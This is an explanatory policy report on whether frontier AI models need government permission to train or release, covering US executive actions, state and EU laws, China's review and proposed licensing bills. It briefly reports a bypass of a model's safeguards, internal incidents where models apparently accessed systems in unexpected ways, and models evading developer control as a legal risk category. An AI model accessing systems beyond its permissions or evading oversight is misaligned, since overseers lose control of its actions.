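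## Does anyone need permission to train or release a frontier model today?

As of December 2026, no country or American state appears to require developers to get permission before a training run. China does review many AI services before companies can offer them to the public. American law requires no such review, but in June 2026 the federal government imposed restrictions that took two of Anthropic's models offline, and it asked OpenAI to hold back one of its own. It cleared all three within a month.

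### Training

A company with enough chips and electricity could start the largest training run in history without permission from an AI regulator. If it planned to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the European Commission. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must give notice within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing well in advance, so the notice can be due before the run is finished. But the developer can continue training without an answer from the Commission, so this is a registration requirement, not a permit.

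Executive Order 14110 imposed a comparable reporting duty in the United States until President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. His own order on frontier models relies on developers to participate voluntarily.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. The next month Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the White House was studying a security review before release and compared it to new drug approval, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026).

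The order Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker than that. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, makes that decision after consulting other officials. They also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

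1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
3. work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can improve their defenses

The 30 days come before any trusted partner gets the model, so officials could examine it well before the public hears of it. But the benchmark measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers.

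The order also states that nothing in this section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This prevents officials from citing the section as their authority for such a requirement, but it does not promise that the government won't impose one. A later section preserves whatever powers agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used a power of that kind ten days later.

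The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the problem. The order also came with no new funding.

### Two models go offline

On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would now need a license to provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

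According to Rasser, who works at a technology policy group, the letter came about because security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary, and the letter arrived after about 24 hours of scrambling. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Six weeks after the letter, it was still unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim.

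Rasser objects that a private report from a competitor, Amazon, had shut down Anthropic's products. This is a fair complaint about the procedure, though Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its motives are hard to judge. The government's motives were also open to suspicion, because in March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on the military's use of its models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could see personal animosity as a factor, but does not base the argument on it.

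The controls ended on June 30, when Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted them and said it would begin restoring access the next day. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department acted after reviewing the national security concerns, and that Anthropic had worked with the government. The controls ended because the department that had imposed them reversed its decision, not because of a court ruling or a deadline.

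The legality of the controls is doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which restricts sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners inside the country. But when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server, the model never leaves the server. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued on June 23, arguing that no statute could support the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were legal.

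### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to everyone, but when it previewed the model on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. This account comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposes the arrangement, but the article quotes statements by OpenAI and Altman.

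The government then became involved in choosing who could use models before their general release. Anthropic and OpenAI had each run an early-access program for organizations that wanted to find and fix weaknesses in their software. In July, CNBC reported that the partner lists for both programs now needed government approval, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's anonymous sources disputed that.

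### A framework nobody outside can read

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day. It still had not published it by September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.

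By then the framework's secrecy was itself in dispute. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reports a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies had seen the rules in a preview that mostly excluded developers of open-source models.

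A small developer that does not know the rules cannot prepare for them, which gives large companies an advantage. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this would be regulatory capture only if the large companies had sought that advantage.

The framework had still not been published on October 13. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders did not yet know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops a developer from sharing a model with foreign governments.

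### Is this licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, thinks it is. In his view, the administration now sets the standards a powerful model must meet and decides who sees it first and when the public can have it. The export controls on Anthropic show every other developer what could happen if it refused a request. OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, which Conner thinks was no coincidence. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries that a president could use the same secret process to hold back one company's model and approve a competitor's, or to give one political party early access before an election.

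The administration says it has no licensing system. By its account, its order disclaims one, developers choose whether to take part, and the Commerce Department restricted two models over a security concern, then lifted the restriction after reviewing it.

The critics have the better argument about June and July. OpenAI wanted a full launch but held back because officials asked it to, and waited until they agreed. Whatever the legal form, it was in much the same position as a permit applicant.

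The evidence that this has become a permanent system is weaker. It covers two companies and three models over a few weeks, and no developer is known to have refused a request in that time. If one did, the response would show whether the scheme is voluntary in practice. It would be if nothing happened to the company, but not if the Commerce Department sent it a letter like Lutnick's.

It would also be a poor licensing regime. Of the seven parts of any such regime, the public knows for certain who decides which models are covered, because the order names the NSA director. The trigger is classified, and the standard for clearing a model is in the unpublished framework. By contrast, the British scientists who complained bitterly about the Home Secretary's refusals in the 1870s could read the act he was applying. The order also gives a refused developer no appeal, and it expressly creates no right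 enforceable in court.

None of these events involved permission to train. Anthropic and OpenAI had finished the models before officials intervened, and there is no sign that anyone in government has tried to stop a training run.

### The accord and the auditors

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered the government that day to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

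*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that followed a summer of alarming safety failures. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

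The accord contained no dates. In October the White House's AI task force adopted its charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. The task force, which the government calls the SI Force, met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

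| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

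The White House wants the controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such controls would address incidents like those during OpenAI's internal evaluations earlier in the year.

But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive a first report in 2028, and still keep its pledge. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the auditor will have some reason to please the company.

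The biologists' voluntary moratorium of 1974 seems to have held, but it involved a fairly small group of academics waiting for several months, while the accord relies on companies in fierce competition to supervise themselves indefinitely.

### What the states require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. They require developers to publish information, manage severe risks and report serious incidents.

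California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act came first and has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act defines these as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve something like help with a biological weapon, an AI system committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

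When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report on the model, including a summary of its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. The state does not review the report first.

The developer largely writes its own rules. The act requires it to describe what level of danger would make it respond and how, but the state does not set that level. Breaking its published framework is an offense. This gives a careful developer some reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate than a strict one.

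The act also requires large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Officials may therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release, but the act gives them no power to stop the developer from using it.

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final law followed California's much more closely, but it adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

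### What the EU requires

The EU imposes heavier duties on developers. Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its developer must test it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce its risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Signatories agree to send the Commission a report on each model's risks, normally by the time they release the model.

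| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

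A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a European fine of $300 million. California's maximum fine for a single violation would be $1 million, or 0.01% of that revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to affect when the company releases a model, and bad publicity probably matters more to it.

The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It acts after a model is on the market, and the developer does not need its approval beforehand. This arrangement resembles what Biber and Ruhl call a general permit. No American state's frontier AI law grants a comparable power.

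### China's review before release

China comes closest to requiring a formal permit for release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators test the service and can ask for changes before they accept the filing, so a company has to wait for their answer before launching a general-purpose chatbot.

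The reviewers are mainly interested in the service's output, especially on politics. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it internally without this review, but would need the review before putting the same model into a public chatbot.

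## What would the proposed AI licenses require, and who supports or opposes them?

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licenses of companies that ignored safety standards. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper presented licensing as one possible way to enforce standards that experts still had to write. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a framework under which an independent body would license companies building sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Licensed companies would have had to manage their risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents.

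Federal interest in licensing then declined. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that the federal government worried about overregulation and opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. Altman also changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Hawley and Blumenthal later introduced a more modest bill. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program for the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill's text, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), describes the program as a way to give Congress evidence for later regulation.

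The AI incidents of summer 2026 renewed interest in licensing. By mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In the House, eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

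### The bills before Congress

Four proposals now set out what a federal law might look like, and only two of them would make a developer wait for permission.

| Bill | What needs permission | Who decides | Main sanctions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusal of approval | Newly introduced in the Senate |
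| SAFE AI Act | Nothing in advance | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop a model | Discussion draft in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Nothing in advance, but auditors need a license | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Power to block a dangerous model | Introduced in the House in July, since revised |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Developing or deploying "advanced" AI | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" | Introduced in the House as H.R. 10538 |

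Any of these bills that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, where Democrats will have the majority.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to an ordinary permit system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it "a full-on licensing regime" because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. But under a statute, a company that was refused approval could ask a court whether officials had followed the law.

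Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Developers would have to maintain safety frameworks, report incidents and let outsiders check their work. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said companies should be able to show that they have done the necessary work before a system is widely used.

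If the new regulator were understaffed, MONITOR could keep a safe model off the market because developers would have to wait for approval. SAFE AI only gives officials the power to block a model, so slow reviews would let models out, and the public would be protected only if somebody noticed the danger in time.

### What the FRONTIER Act would license

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with cosponsors who included the Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a system whose requirements grow with the size of the developer. The July text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets two tiers for companies that train frontier models:

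- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and pay an independent third party to audit its compliance every year.
- A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. An "independent verification organization" must also assess whether its plan and its safety practices are good enough.

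Under the July bill, the government would license these verification organizations rather than the companies building the models. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. Officials would have to revoke an organization's license if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The organization could keep its license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

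Under the standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people, which is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. If the auditor also expects the model to save 5,000 lives through better medical care, the model passes on a simple reading of the text.

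British inspectors make a similar comparison when they license an animal experiment, but they have experience with earlier experiments of the same kind. Nobody has comparable experience with AI disasters, so an auditor could instead put the chance at one in 100, which would give an expected loss of 10,000 lives and reverse the answer. The standard also doesn't limit how much danger a model may create if it is useful enough. Parliament gave embryo researchers a fixed limit, which is much harder to weaken by argument.

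The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July text of FRONTIER as "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power added. That version would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, as would MONITOR and SAFE AI, and that all three bills would let the government block dangerous models. They consider FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three.

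### The superintelligence ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill is much more ambitious. It would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new department had written safety rules, and would then require federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Wilkins reports that developers would need the department's credentials for advanced work and would have to give its secretary complete access to their data centers and computer systems. Wilkins also reports that individuals who broke the rules could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

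The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, would make superintelligence illegal, with no permit available. The sponsors' summary gives two definitions. One covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The other covers a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so.

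The second definition makes it harder to see the bill mainly as a permit system. "Match" is a low bar for superintelligence, and companies are trying to build models that match skilled people at most office work. A strict official could rule the next generation of ordinary commercial models illegal, leaving the department with little to license. Some supporters would welcome that result. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking personally, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

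Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The election made passage somewhat more likely, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to make a pause and a superintelligence ban top priorities. Wilkins notes that it is still unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support these measures.

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a narrower bill that would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophes and would let the government block unsafe releases. A company could challenge a block in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws and that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce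 Committee, published her own framework in October that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

### What the companies ask for

OpenAI no longer asks for the license that Altman proposed in 2023. Its 2026 blueprint for a federal framework relies on evaluations by certified outside assessors and would displace state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that much of this depends on things that do not exist yet, including the assessors and any agreed way to measure loss of control. Congress could override state laws quickly, but building a profession of competent assessors will take years. If Congress acted before they were ready, there would be little enforcement in the meantime.

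In July 2025, Anthropic published a transparency proposal that would require the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, protect whistleblowers and not lie about their compliance. Developers would not need approval. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei went further and called on the industry to slow down. Lau and colleagues report that OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging to slow down and paused training of its most capable models.

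In its 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, Google instead called for federal law to replace state rules on frontier models. It favored having the agencies that already oversee each sector regulate particular uses of AI.

Both companies made their proposals before the incidents of 2026, and their views may have changed since. Still, a chief executive saying that AI development should slow down is very different from a company asking for an official who can make it slow down, because a company can stop keeping its own pledge whenever it chooses.

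### Why supporters want permission in advance

Supporters of licensing argue first that some mistakes are permanent. A company cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded, or a pathogen that somebody has made with a model's help. In an open letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies argued that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The groups asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before companies use them internally as well as before release. They did not specifically ask for a license, although standards like these would be the main part of one.

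Competition gives companies a reason to take risks they might collectively regret. Suppose a three-month delay would cut the chance that a new model causes a disaster from 2% to 1%, and that the disaster would cost the world $10 trillion. The delay is worth $100 billion to the world. But the owners of a developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that amount, so the delay is worth only $5 billion to them. If a rival would take $20 billion in sales by launching first, the owners do better by launching now.

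The figures are invented, but they illustrate a real incentive. A rule that made both companies wait would remove most of the lost sales, so an executive might sincerely want regulation while doing nothing unilaterally. Lawsuits after the event are also a weak substitute for a permit, because in this example a court cannot collect $10 trillion from a company worth $500 billion.

OpenAI's pause is some evidence against this argument, since it shows that a leading developer will sometimes stop without a legal order. But OpenAI paused during a time of public alarm, after its main competitor had called for the whole industry to slow down. Representative Jacobs says Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise".

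Licensing assumes that someone can recognize a dangerous model before it does harm. If tests can't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, a permit requirement delays both, and whether it helps depends on what researchers learn during the delay.

### Would a license protect the biggest companies?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), borrowed an old comparison with Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. In his view, sincere believers in AI risk are the Baptists, and chief executives who want a small group of government-approved suppliers are the bootleggers. It was natural to suspect Altman of self-interest, because he asked for licensing in 2023, when OpenAI had the leading model.

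Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to companies that are already huge. Under FRONTIER's July text, a startup that has spent $900 million on AI in three years is below the lower tier. A company just above the threshold that spent $20 million on compliance would add 2% to its costs. This answers the worry about startups fairly well, and OpenAI's retreat from licensing suggests that the leading companies do not think it would benefit them.

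It does less for developers that publish their weights. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users or switch the model off, so a regulator following MONITOR's approach might reasonably refuse to permit an open model with abilities it would allow in a hosted one. Small businesses that build on open models would then have to buy access from the large companies, even if no rule applied to the small businesses themselves. Supporters can argue that preventing an irreversible release justifies this drawback.

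### Who would control the officials?

Licensing also gives power to the government. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to Anderljung and colleagues, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued that if AI is very powerful, limiting it to the state and a few approved companies would give them enormous power over everyone else. He preferred wide access so that many people could build defenses.

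Defenders of licensing usually reply that secret approval is worse, and that the United States already had a form of it in the summer of 2026. A president who can hold back a model with a phone call has fewer constraints than one whose officials must apply a published standard. This argument is persuasive for MONITOR, although courts have yet to decide how far the Constitution allows such controls. It is less persuasive for H.R. 10538, under which a secretary would define "advanced" AI and could change the definition as technology moved. FRONTIER's July text gives officials much less discretion, since they could raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

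Wide access works if defenders gain as much from a new model as attackers do. That is plausible for software, where the same tool can find a flaw and help fix it. It is less plausible for biology, because anyone can download a model in an afternoon, while a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute.

### Would it delay useful work?

A permit requirement would sometimes delay a safe model. Suppose one in 50 new frontier models is seriously dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. Over 50 models, officials would wrongly hold about five safe ones and have an 80% chance of catching the dangerous one, or roughly six safe models held for each dangerous one caught.

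Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm the delays prevent. Six delays of two months would be a small burden if the seventh model could have caused a pandemic, but a large one if it would only have helped criminals steal credit card numbers. Better tests would benefit developers as much as the public, since cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would leave only about one safe model delayed.

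Supporters add that a permit could come with a deadline, like the 30 days in the White House's voluntary scheme. The American nuclear record gives reason for caution, because Congress repeatedly had to tell the regulator to work faster.

### Models, uses or companies?

Howard also objected that a model is a general-purpose tool. A hospital or a thief can use the same ability to write software, and no test of the model alone can show which of them will. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI, much as they punish fraud without licensing word processors.

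Rules on uses work when there is a user to punish and the punishment deters. They do not address incidents like OpenAI's in 2026, which happened inside the company, before there was a customer to punish. Laws against murder also do little to deter a terrorist who expects to die. Rules on uses are still the better tool for most ordinary harms, such as a biased hiring program, and none of the bills needs to replace them.

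*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes regulating AI companies rather than individual models. The rules would apply to developers that spend very large sums on AI research, whatever models they are training. An official could then review a company's security, internal use of AI and treatment of whistleblowers together. A rule tied to one model misses much of this, and developers keep changing how they make models.

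Many of the dangers come from how a company behaves, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, but a well-run company can still make a bad decision, which is why Britain licenses the laboratory and the project separately. FRONTIER partly combines the two approaches, because a developer's spending and revenue can place it in the upper tiers only if it has also trained a very large model.

### Private certifiers

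Ball separately proposed, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that government authorize and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The government could withdraw authorization from a private body that did its job badly.

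The arrangement is attractive because private bodies can move quickly. They can pay for scarce experts and revise their standards without waiting for federal rulemaking. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of arrangement, supported FRONTIER on similar grounds in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. He wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world results.

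Competition could also reward the most lenient verifier, as it could among the White House accord's auditors. FRONTIER's rule on revoking auditors' licenses partly addresses this, but it takes effect after a model has failed, when the harm may already have happened. Under Ball's version, a developer that thinks it is unlikely to lose in court also gains little from legal protection, so the most confident company might stay out. Someone harmed by a certified model's misuse could lose the chance to sue its developer. The proposal is better suited to serious but recoverable risks than to the catastrophes that led people to ask for licenses.

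### Would China pull ahead?

Many opponents of licensing think that delaying American developers helps China. How much it helps depends on which step requires the permit. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one, and American officials take two months to review each model before release. If the developer keeps working on its next model during the review, every release comes out two months late, and the lead falls to four months and stays there. If the review instead comes before each training run, and the developer can do nothing useful while it waits, each generation adds another two months of delay and the lead is gone after three generations.

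This assumes that China's schedule is fixed, but American policy affects it. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to that computing power completely. If so, chip controls could delay Chinese releases by more than a short review would delay American ones. But Moonshot has an interest in describing the controls as harmful, and smuggling or better Chinese chips could reduce their effect.

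China's plans also weaken the claim that it is a rival that will accept no restraint. On November 3 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Such statements are easy to make, and none of them commits China to limiting a training run. China's existing review of public chatbots is better evidence that Beijing will make its companies wait, though mostly for political reasons.

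On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to seek an international AI agreement called the "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office says it would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Nobody has signed it, and an agreement on those subjects would not oblige any country to license training. It could still make licensing easier, because independent checks and shared incident reports would give each government some idea of whether the others were limiting their AI development.

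The rivalry objection is therefore weak against a review of a month or two before release, but much stronger against the indefinite pause in H.R. 10538. Sanders and Casar partly accept the objection, since their bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. But the American pause would begin without waiting for those agreements, so its supporters have to believe that other countries would either pause too or be too far behind to reach superintelligence before the pause ends.

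## What should trigger a permit for a training run?

H.R. 10538 is the only bill now before Congress that would require developers to get permission before training a model. Anyone applying such a rule can rely only on a plan and a forecast, because there is no trained model to test.

The forecast can still be useful. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes "scaling laws", which relate the computation and data used in pretraining to how well the finished model predicts text. Models that predict text better also tend to be better at practical tasks, and companies have made huge investments on that basis. But models sometimes have abilities that nobody expected. An official could learn from the forecast roughly how strong a model will be overall, but much less about whether it could break into a hospital's network.

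### Estimating the computation

Most existing rules use a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which legal duties apply. The standard estimate for a training run is:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For each parameter and token, making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, which gives the 6.

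Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training one with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, just above California's threshold of 10^26.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N counts only those active parameters. If the first model had 2 trillion parameters but used a tenth of them for each token, training it would still take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An official who used the total by mistake would get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold.

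The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer knows both numbers before it starts. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve AI models much as the US government approves aircraft designs, adds that computation is easy to measure and strongly correlated with risk. The formula estimates only pretraining compute, so the developer has to add the compute used in later training. FRONTIER's July text counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) toward its threshold of 10^26.

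### Where a compute threshold fails

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models require large clusters of chips that officials monitor, and if models below the threshold are not dangerous. The second condition is already doubtful.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, might still have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, since McCandlish said only "most".

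Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June. McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic is more believable than companies usually are because it gave away a trade secret, that most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs, to support a rule that would cover more of its own models.

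The reason is that training methods keep improving. *Certified Safe* gives an older example, in which a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years. It would be just as dangerous but far below California's threshold. A regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same abilities, but FRONTIER's July text only lets officials raise it. *Certified Safe* chose a threshold of 10^26 on the expectation that the largest future models would exceed it, but that threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

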